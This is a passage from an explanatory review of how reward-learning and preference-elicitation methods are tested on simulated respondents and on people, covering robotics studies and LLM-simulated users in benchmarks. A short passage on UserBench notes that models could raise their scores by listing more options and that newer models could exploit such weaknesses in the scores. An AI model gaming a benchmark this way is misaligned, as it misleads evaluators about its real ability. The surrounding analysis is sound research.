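Metcalf and colleagues scored the agents only by the task reward. Their results are good evidence that people and the formula differed, but they don't show which was closer to the assigned task. A direct way to interpret the late gap would be to give new participants the original instructions, show them the finished agents side by side, and ask which does the task better. If they chose the agents trained on human labels, the formula would be a poor measure of the assigned task.

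### Instructions that differ from the formula

Instructions can also contradict the scoring formula outright. Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP with 16 people. This method gives an agent's early random movements the lowest possible reward before anyone answers a question, so people don't have to use their answers to teach the agent that random movement is bad. Seven participants judged clips of a pendulum and 12 judged clips of a pole attached to a moving cart, with three doing both. The goal was to swing the pole up and balance it. Each person answered questions for both SDP and PEBBLE, one of the algorithms in B-Pref, with a limit of 40 answers for the pendulum and 48 for the cart.

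In both tasks, SDP was significantly better on final performance or performance over the whole of training. In the cart task, it did about as well with people as with a program. The researchers found no significant differences by gender, age or education, but the groups were too small to detect any but very large ones.

Participants received the goal and advice on how to judge the clips. They were told to prefer the clip in which the pole swings higher, even if both attempts are bad, and that a pole whirling in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves. In the Control Suite's code, however, the pendulum earns reward only while the pole is within 8 degrees of upright. A program using that formula would rate a small swing and a large one equally if neither reached the top. It would also rate a whirling pole above one that hangs still, because the whirling pole passes through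 the top on every turn.

People who follow this advice answer according to a different reward from the one in the formula, and that reward may be more useful to a beginner. The comparison between SDP and PEBBLE is still reasonable, since participants had the same advice for both. But if people and the program had produced different results on the pendulum, that would have been poor evidence of human error.

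*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* used ratings instead of comparisons. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Each person chose how many grades to use, and the choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some people gave a particular grade to only one clip, whereas the paper's simulated tests on fixed sets of clips had an equal number of clips for each grade.

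The human ratings were therefore a harder test of R4, the paper's new method, which uses only the order of the grades. An older method, RbRL, also needs boundaries that set the range of returns for each grade. With human ratings, R4's final return was −27.7 on the reaching task, compared with −44.6 for RbRL, and 1,410 on the hopping task, compared with 724. R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

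Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. The paper treats this as a sign that human feedback captures preferences that the task reward leaves out. The instructions may have contributed, since they told people to favour slow, controlled movements in the reaching task and to judge the hopping robot by how many hops it completed. The differences could also have come from carelessness or from standards that shifted during the session. Showing each person some of the clips twice would help distinguish a consistent personal standard from noise. If the ratings do contain preferences beyond the task reward, the study's score doesn't measure how well the final agents learned them, because it is based on the task reward.

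People may not follow the formula even when they can see the numbers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total reward displayed above each one, to help with pairs that were hard to judge. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower reward because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect.

### One reward, two ways to answer

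Even if people know the assigned reward exactly, the experimenter still has to assume something about how they turn it into answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied this with a game in which a van drives across a grid. An ordinary move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants learned these values by playing, and then compared pairs of short paths.

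The usual response model adds up the reward within each path, which the researchers call its partial return. An alternative is to judge a path by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible play. Suppose two paths start from the same place. Path A crosses three coins and scores 0, and it ends where the van can earn up to 41 more points. Path B crosses no coins and scores −3, but it ends closer to the destination, where the van can earn up to 47 more. Path A has the higher partial return, but Path B has the lower regret because the van can still finish with 44 points instead of 41.

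The researchers tried several ways of getting people to follow one of these rules. The table shows the percentage of choices the rule predicted correctly, with and without each intervention.

| Change | Rule | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score for each path | Partial return | 49% | 75% |
| Display the score for each path | Regret | 56% | 76% |
| Teach the rule | Partial return | 54% | 76% |
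| Teach the rule | Regret | 69% | 75% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 60% | 86% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Regret | 73% | 73% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 55% | 65% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 70% | 69% |

In all four control groups, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. This is a problem for simulations such as B-Pref, whose teachers add up the reward within a clip. In some of these groups, partial return predicted choices little better than chance, even though the participants had passed a test on the game's rules. A method that assumes partial return could therefore do badly even with people who understand the assigned reward and are paying attention.

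Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made people's answers fit partial return significantly better. The wording intended to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?", had no significant effect.

Training worked better, but some people didn't accept the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants trained in the same game rated their agreement with partial return at 4.2 on average and with regret at 6.3. Following the rule more closely didn't always improve the learned reward either. When the learning algorithm assumed partial return, answers from people trained to use partial return led to worse learned rewards than the control group's answers did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from such answers under the partial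 return model.

This training is meant to change how people express a reward without changing the reward itself. Assigning the reward helps test this because the experimenter knows which reward the answers should reflect. If people answered from their own preferences, it would be much harder to tell whether the training had changed those preferences too.

### Checking that people have learned the reward

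Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed participants who scored poorly on a quiz about the game or preferred a path that ended with hitting a sheep to one that didn't. They removed 19 of 49 participants from the experiment that taught people a rule in a single game, and 33 of 60 from the one that changed the question. The remaining people were more likely to be using the assigned reward, but the exclusions also removed some of the inattention and confusion that a human study is supposed to test, so the results may be too favourable to the methods.

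The researchers also removed people unevenly across groups. When they taught people a rule, they removed only 1 of the 11 who learned regret, but 9 of the 19 in each of the other two groups. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the remaining people were no longer a random split of those who had started.

Teaching can itself cause fatigue. In one test, people learned a rule in one game and then had to apply it in another. Those taught regret rated their difficulty focusing at 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.2 for those taught partial return. The researchers suspect that this is why teaching regret had no effect on choices in the new game. Much of the fatigue may have come from learning the assigned reward, which people with their own preferences wouldn't need to do.

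Paying participants according to how well the final robot scores on the assigned reward would bring these studies closer to Smith's. Participants would have a reason to care about the result, though payment wouldn't help anyone who had misunderstood the instructions. The studies still couldn't test whether a method can identify what people themselves want. Someone judging mushrooms from a list of weights has no taste of their own to identify, and nothing to add to the six features the experimenter chose. They also have little reason to change their mind when they see an unexpected example.

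## When the same methods were tested on formula-based respondents and on people

A paired study tests the same methods on simulated respondents and on people, which shows whether the method that best recovers a known reward also gets the best proxy scores. With people, the methods can keep the same order, show a weaker difference that could be due to chance, or reverse order. Four robotics studies compare at least two methods on both kinds of respondent. A study of YouTube Music and one of heart transplants pair simulated and real respondents in other ways.

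### Two studies in which the order held

Basu and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask which feature decided a choice between two car trajectories, in addition to asking which trajectory is preferred. The methods with and without the extra question used the same pool of 7,000 pairs. To learn from the extra answer, the researchers assumed that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. If the news reader with weights (3, 1) compares articles with features (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), science contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and local interest contributes 1 × 1 = 1. With a rationality coefficient of 1 for this question, the reader then names science 62% of the time.

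The feature question still led on all four recovery scores when the researchers added errors to the respondents' answers and ran each of the 20 true weight vectors 100 times (p < 0.0001).

The simulation also influenced the design of the human study, in which the researchers let participants skip questions. For one true reward, the probability that the method gave to weights near the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8 when simulated respondents could skip the feature question if no feature stood out. Surprisingly, programming the method to expect skipped questions lowered that probability to 0.23.

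Ten students with driving experience answered 20 queries for each method. The researchers then computed the best trajectory under each learned reward in ten new road scenes and showed participants both. Participants chose the feature method's trajectory 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on all four statements about it, including whether they would like to ride in the car. The methods therefore ranked in the same order with people as with simulated respondents. However, the researchers counted a comparison and its feature question as one query, so the feature method could collect twice as many answers. Its advantage might be smaller if both methods took the same amount of the person's time.

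Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compared two rules for choosing questions. Volume removal, a popular rule at the time, chooses the question expected to eliminate the most candidate weights. After an answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer, and it counts the total probability lost as progress. The researchers proved that this rule gives the highest possible value to a useless question, one whose two options are identical. Every candidate then loses half its probability whatever the person says, and no question with two options can be expected to remove more than half.

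Information gain avoids the flaw by subtracting the respondent's uncertainty about the answer from the method's. With the two possible readers from earlier, weighted (2, 0) and (0, 2) and at even odds, the reader is equally likely to pick black holes or the town council, so the method's uncertainty is 1 bit. Each reader would pick their favourite 88% of the time, an uncertainty of 0.53 bits, so the question is worth 0.47 bits. A question between two identical articles is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits, but volume removal gives both questions the same value.

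The simulations used 100 random weight vectors in each of four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. In all four, alignment rose faster when questions were chosen by information gain. Simulated respondents also gave fewer wrong answers to these questions than to those chosen by volume removal, but only slightly fewer than to random questions.

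The researchers could not count real people's wrong answers, so they asked how easy the questions were. Fifteen people did the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). After the driving and tossing tasks, they also compared the best trajectory under each of the two learned rewards and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the arm out of this comparison because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long.

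### What a fitted β depends on

Basu and colleagues needed a reward to fit β in their pilot, which gave a β of 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 with feature questions. They therefore estimated each user's weights, treated the estimates as the true weights, and chose the β that made the user's answers to new queries most probable.

Any error in the estimated weights makes the person look less consistent. Suppose the news reader, with weights (3, 1) and β = 1, answers the three test pairs from the earlier accuracy example many times. If an experimenter uses the mistaken estimate A = (1, 1), scaled to the same length as the true weights, the best-fitting β is about 0.5. It is lower because the formula can account for choices that conflict with A only as errors, even though the reader is as consistent as before.

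Errors in the estimated weights would probably have lowered β less for the feature method, because it chose pairs of trajectories that differed in few features. When two trajectories differ in one feature, the estimated weights predict the better one as long as the weight on that feature has the right sign. When they differ in several, the relative sizes of the weights also matter. Some of the gap between 1.6 and 5.65 may therefore come from errors in the estimates.

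People may also have been more accurate. Pilot users gave an average of 6.0 out of 7 to the statement that feature questions had improved their ability to compare trajectories. Both methods chose questions by volume removal, which Bıyık and colleagues later found produces pairs that people struggle to tell apart. This could have hurt plain comparisons more, because the feature method also needed pairs in which one feature stood out.

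The exact noise levels used in the simulation are unclear. One figure's caption gives a β of 5 for plain comparisons and 2 for comparisons with a feature question, the reverse of the order in the pilot. If the caption is correct, the feature method won even though its respondents made noisier comparisons. If the labels are swapped, the simulation gave the feature method more reliable respondents, a choice based partly on estimated weights. For the feature answers, the researchers cautiously used a coefficient of 2.5, although the pilot suggested 3.8.

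### Better predictions but similar ratings

In their driving simulation, Wilde and colleagues compared slider answers with choices that included an "about equal" option. Sliders led to higher alignment and relative reward whether questions were chosen by information gain, maximum regret or at random (p < 0.001 in every case). The table shows the simulation results for information gain, then the results from the 14 people who trained the drink-serving robot using both kinds of answer, also with information gain.

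| Score | Choices | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment after 20 questions, simulated | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Relative reward after 20 questions, simulated | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Log-likelihood of ten held-out answers, people | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| Rating of the robot's final movement out of 5, people | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of answering out of 5, people | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The advantage in predicting people's answers was significant (p < 0.001), but the difference in ratings was not. In the other experiment, 18 people answered randomly chosen questions, and the slider again led to better predictions (−36.2 against −51.2). This time the final movement learned from choices was rated slightly higher (3.9 against 3.6), but again the difference was not significant. In both experiments, people found choices easier (p < 0.01) and did not find the slider significantly more expressive.

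Whether the methods kept the same order with people therefore depends on the proxy score. The results for people resemble those in the simulation, where the slider did clearly better than choices on alignment but barely better on relative reward, because choices already led to nearly the best trajectory. Participants rated the final movements around 4 out of 5 on average, which left little room for improvement. The researchers suggest that a harder task might reveal a difference.

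The held-out questions also used sliders, which could have favoured the method that learned from slider answers. To check this, the researchers reanalysed the 18 people's answers, using seven questions for learning and three slider answers and three choices for testing. The slider still led to better predictions (p < 0.05), but half of the test answers were slider answers. A method that learns from sliders also learns how readily someone pushes a slider to its end, which helps it predict other slider answers without improving its estimate of what the person likes. A test on choices alone would avoid this problem.

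People's slider answers were noisier than those in the main simulation. The simulation used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, while 0.35 best fitted a pilot with three people. When the researchers raised the simulated noise to 0.3, the slider kept its advantage in alignment and relative reward, but its advantage in log-likelihood, which was large with real people, nearly disappeared. A simulation with roughly the right amount of noise would therefore have been a poor guide to log-likelihood, the score used in the human study. The researchers think the high noise estimate may mean that their response model is inaccurate.

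The same study's comparison between information gain and random questions gave a clearer result. Information gain produced better alignment in the slider simulation, and with people it did better on both proxy scores. It led to more accurate predictions of their slider answers (p < 0.001), and its final movements received higher ratings, 4.2 against 3.6 (p ≈ 0.05).

### When people ranked the best learner last

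Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, tested three methods that show several robot movements and ask the respondent to rank them:

- Information gain, the rule already described, may show movements that the person dislikes.
- CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples movements from one region of the feature space and shifts that region towards those the person ranks highly. The options improve over time, but they are often too similar to tell apart.
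- CMA-ES-IG, the researchers' new method, samples from a shifting region in the same way and then picks movements that differ enough to be informative.

In the simulation, 100 respondents each ranked four movements 30 times, with errors that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Besides alignment and regret, the researchers measured query quality, the average true reward of the movements a method showed. They calculated each score over the whole series of rankings, so a method that learned early scored better than one that caught up at the end.

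In the human study, 14 participants taught a robot arm how to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small expressive robot called Blossom to make happy, sad and angry gestures. They spent five minutes with each method on each robot, ranking three movements at a time. They then rated each method from 0 to 8 on how easy it was and how much the robot seemed to adapt to them, and ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

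| Score | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 8 features | 0.848 | 0.834 | 0.828 |
| Regret, 8 features | 0.331 | 0.479 | 0.393 |
| Query quality, 8 features | −0.001 | 0.688 | 0.746 |
| Alignment, 16 features | 0.606 | 0.691 | 0.717 |
| Regret, 16 features | 1.243 | 0.995 | 0.759 |
| Query quality, 16 features | −0.003 | 0.601 | 0.673 |
| Ease, people | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
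| Perceived adaptation, people | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Overall ranking, people | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

The movements in the human study had four features for the arm and six for Blossom, so the simulation with eight features is the closest match. In that simulation, information gain had the highest alignment and the lowest regret, but people ranked it last. Their overall ranking is the reverse of the order by alignment, although the three alignments differ by only 0.02. People ranked CMA-ES-IG significantly above both other methods.

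Ranking the methods by query quality gave the same order as people's ranking of the methods. Computing query quality also requires the true reward, which is known in simulation, so the experimenter could have predicted people's ranking there by choosing this score. With information gain, the average quality of the options stayed near zero through all 30 rankings, and a person who keeps seeing mediocre movements may conclude that the robot isn't learning.

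The human study does not show that information gain learned people's preferences less well. Participants could press a button to see the movement that the method predicted they would like best, but the researchers neither asked them to compare the final movements nor tested the learned rewards on further choices. Alignment measures what the method has learned, while the ratings mostly reflect the experience of teaching it. A robot's owner might care about both, especially if a frustrating method would make them stop teaching early.

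How people rank a method also depends heavily on which methods it is compared with. Bıyık and colleagues found information gain easier for people than volume removal, but here it ranked second of three methods on ease and last overall.

### Simulated and live users of YouTube Music

New users of YouTube Music see a scrolling page of artists, select the ones they like and stop whenever they want. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, built simulated users to test methods for choosing which artists to show. They used neural networks trained on records of people who had joined earlier, rather than the Bradley–Terry formula with randomly drawn weights. One network generates a list of favourite artists, based on what those people listened to after joining. Another determines at each step whether the simulated user selects an artist and whether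 they continue.

The list of favourites acts as a hidden preference, but it may differ from what people would have chosen on their own, because their answers on joining had already influenced the app's recommendations. For both simulated and real users, the researchers counted how many artists a user selected and how many the user saw before stopping. They did not measure how well a method recovered the list, so the study can't show whether methods with good recovery scores do well with people. It does test whether results from simulated and real users agree when both are scored the same way.

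One test compared a new method, which favours artists the user is likely to select, with the existing method. The table shows how the new method's results differed, with 95% confidence intervals for selections.

| Test | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live trial | About 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05% to 3.04%) | −1.25% |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11% to 2.83%) | −1.02% |
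| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03% to 2.36%) | −0.78% |

The simulation came closer than the live trial to the results after launch. Its confidence interval is also narrower, but it accounts only for random variation in which simulated users the program generated. Simulating more users would narrow the interval further without correcting any errors in the neural networks.

The researchers also varied how much weight a method gave to covering a wide range of artists. They simulated nine settings and tried three of them on real users, comparing each with the existing setting of 0.1:

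| Weight on coverage | Change in selections, simulated | Change in selections, live |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% | −0.12% |
| 0.05 | +0.84% | +0.75% |
| 0.2 | +2.35% | +0.79% |

The order is the same in both columns, but this is weak evidence. All the confidence intervals include zero, and a random ordering of three methods would match the live one a sixth of the time. When the researchers split the live data into three periods, each period gave a different order. The simulated and live orders also differed for the number of artists seen, which rose most at a weight of 0.001 in simulation and at 0.2 with real users.

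Simulation was more clearly useful for finding a promising method. The researchers simulated three new versions of the method that favours likely selections and tested the best one on real users, who selected artists at a rate 2.06% higher than with the original version (0.20% to 3.92%). They didn't report live trials of the other two, so one of those might have done even better. Hsu and colleagues warn that developers may discard a method before any real user sees it if a simulator underrates it, whereas a live trial will expose the error if a simulator overrates a method.

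### Forty questions and 75.8% of answers

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* compared six methods in simulation but tested only one of them on people. Respondents compare two possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts, described by six measures such as life years gained per donor and the average distance a heart travels. The method tested on people is a hybrid that first removes weights that conflict with the respondent's answers. If many candidate weights remain, the respondent sorts samples of outcomes to rule out more.

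In the simulation, with 20 random weight vectors, the hybrid needed about as few questions as its best rival, a binary search that works through one attribute at a time. Random questioning did not reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. When simulated respondents made errors, the hybrid's estimate was about 30% closer to the true weights than the binary search's, which was a major reason for choosing the hybrid. These errors changed an answer only when the two options were fairly close in utility. No human participant used the binary search, so the study did not test whether the hybrid's advantage carries over to human errors.

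The 26 people who finished needed an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74), close to the number in simulation. We can learn little about the people from this match, because the method stops when the remaining candidate weights are close together. In its opening phase, each question splits the remaining weights near their centre, so either answer removes many of them. Random answers would also shrink the set of candidates.

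The learned weights predicted 75.8% of participants' answers to ten further random questions, whereas a simulated respondent who never made errors would agree with such accurate weights nearly every time. The figure rose to 80.0% when the 12 answers of "too close to call" were left out, and to 93.6% when misses were also accepted if the learned weights put the two options within 0.1 of each other. Most of the misses therefore involved options that the weights rated as similar, which could result from people's inconsistency or from small errors in the weights.

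People may also have preferences that a weighted sum can't express. To test this, the researchers gave language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The best model predicted 79.2% of their further choices, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum with learned weights. The weighted sum was therefore at least as good as the language models, but the models may not have made full use of the explanations.

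### People who leave before the end

Some people gave up on the heart-transplant questions, after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers removed them from the study. The average of 39.8 questions and the accuracy of 75.8% therefore describe only those who finished. If the people who left were less patient or less sure of their preferences, the method would probably do worse with the full group. For example, if one person had left for every two who finished, and the method could predict the choices of those who left no better than chance, its accuracy for everyone who started would be (2 × 75.8 + 50)/3, or about 67%.

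Drop-outs can also change which method looks best. A tedious method may drive away all but the most careful respondents and then predict their choices very well. A more pleasant method also keeps less consistent people, so its average accuracy may be lower even if it would do better with any given person. The robotics studies report no drop-outs, but their sessions were short, and participants in three of them answered only about 30 to 40 questions in total.

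Hsu and colleagues built simulated respondents that, unlike most, can leave early, because the neural network determines after each artist whether the session continues. In a test with the method that had produced the training data, the distribution of simulated session lengths closely matched that of real sessions. Such a simulation can penalise a new method that drives people away, if people react to it much as they did to the old one.

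In a human study, an experimenter could ask a few test questions early and score the method on everyone who starts, using what it has learned by the time they leave. Early exits would then count against the method instead of being removed from the results.

### How many of the six studies allow a verdict

| Study | Winner in simulation | Result with people | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
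| Basu and colleagues | Comparisons with a feature question, on four recovery scores | 10 people chose its trajectories 74% of the time | Yes |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Information gain over volume removal, on alignment | 15 people found its questions easier and preferred its trajectories in two tasks | Yes |
| Wilde and colleagues | Slider over choices, on alignment and relative reward | 18 and 14 people: better predictions, no significant difference in ratings, choices easier | Yes for predictions, weakened for ratings |
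| Dennler and colleagues | Information gain on alignment and regret, CMA-ES-IG on query quality (8 features) | 14 people ranked CMA-ES-IG first and information gain last | Reversed for alignment, held for query quality |
| Hsu and colleagues | No recovery score | Same order as in simulation for artists selected, but not for artists seen | No verdict |
| The heart-transplant study | Hybrid, for its few questions and tolerance of errors | 26 people used the hybrid only | No verdict |

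Only four of the six studies let us judge whether recovery scores predict proxy scores, and the order clearly held in only two of those. All four are about the movements of robots or cars, and none had more than 32 people in its main comparison. In each, the proposed method did best on at least one of the main human scores. Papers whose new method fails with people may be less likely to be published, so the published studies could overstate how often the order holds.

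## When language models stand in for people

A weighted sum of features can choose between two articles, but it can't write an answer to an open question about someone's hobbies. Researchers who want to test methods that ask such questions, but without recruiting people, usually have a language model answer from a written profile.

Suppose the profile describes a retired engineer who loves science news and takes a mild interest in local affairs. Weights of (3, 1) determine the earlier reader's choice between articles with features (0.9, 1) and (1, 0), but the profile doesn't determine the engineer's. A language model playing the engineer will still pick one, but another model might pick the other, and both choices would fit the profile.

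The "true reward" of a respondent simulated by a language model can mean either its written profile or the model's behaviour when it follows that profile. The experimenter can read and check the profile, but it leaves most choices open. The model's behaviour covers every choice, though it includes habits that nobody wrote into the profile. Puech and colleagues scored against the behaviour of their simulated students. Several recent benchmarks instead use the profile, divided into a checklist of items that a method can find or miss.

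The checklist can be exact, but the score depends on language models in two places. The model playing the respondent has to answer in line with the checklist, and a model often decides whether a question was about a listed item or whether the final result fits it. A mistake in either place changes the score even if the method asked the same questions.

### Revealing a preference and acting on it

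*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models that plan trips by questioning a traveller and searching a database. GPT-4o plays the traveller, whose hidden preferences, such as wanting direct flights, come from a list of 82. The traveller never states a preference outright. Someone who wants direct flights might say that they keep a tight schedule and like to spend little time in transit. The traveller gives such a hint when the model asks about the relevant part of the trip. If the conversation makes no progress for a set number of turns, the traveller volunteers a hint at random.

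The researchers counted the share of preferences that came out in the conversation, which measures disclosure. They also scored the flights, hotels and other options that the model recommended: 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another that met every preference, and 0 for anything else. This is a recovery score, and it needs no judge because the researchers had labelled the options in advance. The two scores can rank models differently:

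| Model | Recommendations allowed for each part of the trip | Preferences revealed | Option score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 27% | 0.33 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | One | 34% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | Several | 15% | 0.71 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Several | 42% | 0.61 |

When a model could recommend several options, the score counted only the best one, so the model could raise its score by listing more options instead of asking more questions. The disclosure measure also counted preferences that the traveller volunteered after the conversation had stalled. These made up more than half of the 29% of preferences that Qwen3-8B, a small model, received in the one-recommendation test. Both models in the table are now well behind the best ones, but a newer model could exploit the same weaknesses in the scores.

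### Rules for releasing hidden items

The hidden items in VagueBench, a benchmark from November 2026, come from real requests to a commercial AI assistant. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) selected 4,930 detailed requests, listed the goals and details in each, and deleted some of those goals and details. One request is for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business meal, at about $120 a person and preferably with a private room. The shortened version is "Palo Alto Japanese food".

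A language model, GLM-5.1, plays the user. It has the list of deleted items and follows five rules:

- It releases an item when a question matches its meaning, whatever the wording.
- It gives an uninformative reply, such as "you decide for me", when a question matches nothing on the list.
- It never volunteers an item.
- It releases each item only once.
- It releases several items together if one question asks about all of them.

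The researchers measured disclosure as the number of items recovered per turn of questioning. A model that asks about the area and the occasion in one question, and about the budget in the next, recovers three items in two turns, for a score of 1.5. They also measured how well the final answer covers the full list:

coverage = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the answer's information that is on the list and R is the share of the list that the answer covers. With five items on the list, an answer that uses three of them and makes one unsupported assumption has P = 0.75 and R = 0.6, for a coverage of 0.67. Coverage is a recovery score, though a language model has to decide which items the answer contains.

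Seven language models asked a question in fewer than 11% of conversations that began with a vague request. The researchers then trained one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask useful questions. After training, it asked a question in 91% of conversations that began with the most heavily cut requests, and its coverage in those conversations rose from 0.38 to 0.67. When users had already given every detail, it asked in only 5% of conversations.

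However, the training used replies from the same simulated user as the test, so the model was trained under the test's release rules. Zhang and colleagues think their gains are likely an "upper bound", because real people may answer partially, change the subject or refuse to elaborate. The rule about releasing several items together also favours questions with several parts, but a person might answer only one.

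The checklist contains only what someone happened to write. If a model asks the simulated restaurant-goer about allergies and the checklist doesn't mention them, the reply will be something like "no particular preference", and the question will count as a wasted turn. The person who sent the original request might have had an important answer.

### Asking only what is necessary

The benchmark *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents that operate phone apps for an invented person, Jordan Avery. The agent can read 3,051 events from Jordan's past, such as restaurant bookings and messages. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out some details. If Jordan asks it to book "my usual restaurant", the agent can find out which restaurant from the history, but it has to ask how many people are coming. Claude Sonnet 5 plays Jordan, using a hidden 92-entry profile and the details missing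 from each task.

The agent's questions get two scores. Recall is the share of necessary details that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its requests for information that covered a new necessary detail. For a third score, a language model compares the agent's actions with the hidden details and judges whether they matched what Jordan wanted.

An agent can act correctly without asking. Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of the details it could not find in the history, yet it correctly made 39% of the decisions that depended on them. The researchers averaged the two figures differently, but lucky guesses probably explain much of the gap. The action score measures whether Jordan got the right result, so it should not count as evidence that the agent had learned what Jordan wanted.

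Asking more questions can also improve the result but burden the user. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to clear up uncertainties before acting, its recall rose from 26% to 85% and its rate of fully successful tasks from 39% to 54%. But its precision fell from 60% to 43%, so most of its requests were now unnecessary.

Ning and colleagues also checked whether the simulated Jordan stuck to the hidden information and answered exactly what the agent had asked. Of 89 answers, 86 (96.6%) did both. One of the other three volunteered a reservation time. The remaining two went beyond the profile, both in tasks where the agent didn't need to ask anything, so the simulated user had to improvise.

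An elicitation method that interviews someone at length would run into such gaps more often than these agents, which asked less than one question per task on average. If 2 in 89 answers were ungrounded and the errors were independent, a 20-answer interview would have a 37% chance of including at least one ungrounded answer. The 96.6% also doesn't measure whether a real person would answer as Jordan did, since Jordan has no human counterpart.

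In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, judged the results and was one of the agents tested. As a judge, it agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave consistent results in the same role. These checks would not detect any advantage that an agent gains from questioning a copy of itself.

### A language model as the response model

The same problem can arise inside an elicitation method. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) adapts information gain to questions in ordinary language. In a game of 20 Questions about a famous person, a language model lists candidates. The method removes those that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes questions and estimates the probability of each answer for every candidate.

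The method values each question by the same subtraction as Bıyık and colleagues' version. In an example from the paper, asking whether the person is European is worth 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal is worth only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because the answer would be almost as uncertain even if the model were told who the person was.

Choudhury and colleagues' method raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting a model to ask questions. This success rate is a recovery score, since a guess at the hidden answer is either right or wrong. If the language model that asks the questions also answers them, the method's assumptions about how the respondent answers are exactly right, as they are when a simulated user follows the Bradley–Terry model and the method assumes it. Choudhury and colleagues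 found that their method also improved film recommendations, even when a different model gave the answers.

Film recommendations are harder to score than a guessing game because a short profile rarely determines whether the person it describes would enjoy a particular film. If a language model rates the recommendations from the profile, its ratings are estimates of what such a person would like. They are therefore closer to proxy scores than to recovery scores, even though the experimenter wrote the profile.

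### Personas that predicted human results

The tests so far measure how well methods do with a language model. Li and colleagues reported how well such results predict results with people, in the same paper as their study with 388 people. They had GPT-4 answer for invented personas, which took a different form for each subject. For news articles, a persona was a short biography, such as that of a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. For email addresses, it was a pattern specifying exactly which addresses were valid. For the question of when it is ethical to steal bread, it was a moral theory, such as Kant's.

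Methods that did better with the personas generally did better with people too in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the task about stealing bread. The researchers suggest that a single prompt may not capture the subtleties of human moral reasoning. The personas may also have been unlike anyone in the human study, because few people follow one moral theory consistently.

For this comparison, the researchers measured effort in turns, because the time a program takes to answer doesn't indicate how long a person would take. They recalculated the human scores the same way. An open question and a yes-or-no question each count as one turn, although the open question usually takes longer to answer. The personas may therefore predict which method learns most from five questions, but not which learns most in five minutes.

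The evidence that personas and people rank the methods similarly is also limited. The human study tested six methods for articles and only four for each of the other subjects, so some of the agreement could be due to chance. Li and colleagues concluded in 2023 that personas could be a useful guide in some cases but were not yet good enough to replace people.

They used the simulated personas to narrow down the human study. Three ways of choosing articles for people to label did about equally well with the personas, so they included only one in the main comparison. If the three would have performed differently with real people, the human study could not have shown it.

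### The right order with the wrong individuals

*PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, allows a much closer comparison because each simulated user has a human counterpart. The study compared ways of personalising a chatbot, not ways of asking questions. It tested four systems based on Meta's Llama models: one trained on each participant's own feedback, one trained on everyone's combined feedback, one with no such training, and one given a written description of the user. Participants talked to all four without knowing which was which, then ranked them.

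GPT-4o then took the place of each participant. In one test, it held its own conversations with the four systems and ranked them. In the other, it read the participant's conversations and ranked the systems based on them. The comparison covers 1,855 matched trials from 497 people.

| Source of the ranking | Overall order of the four systems | Person's favourite identified | Rank correlation with the person |
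|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | Same as people's | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated judging of real conversations | Top two swapped | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | Not applicable | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Random guess | Not applicable | 25% | 0 |

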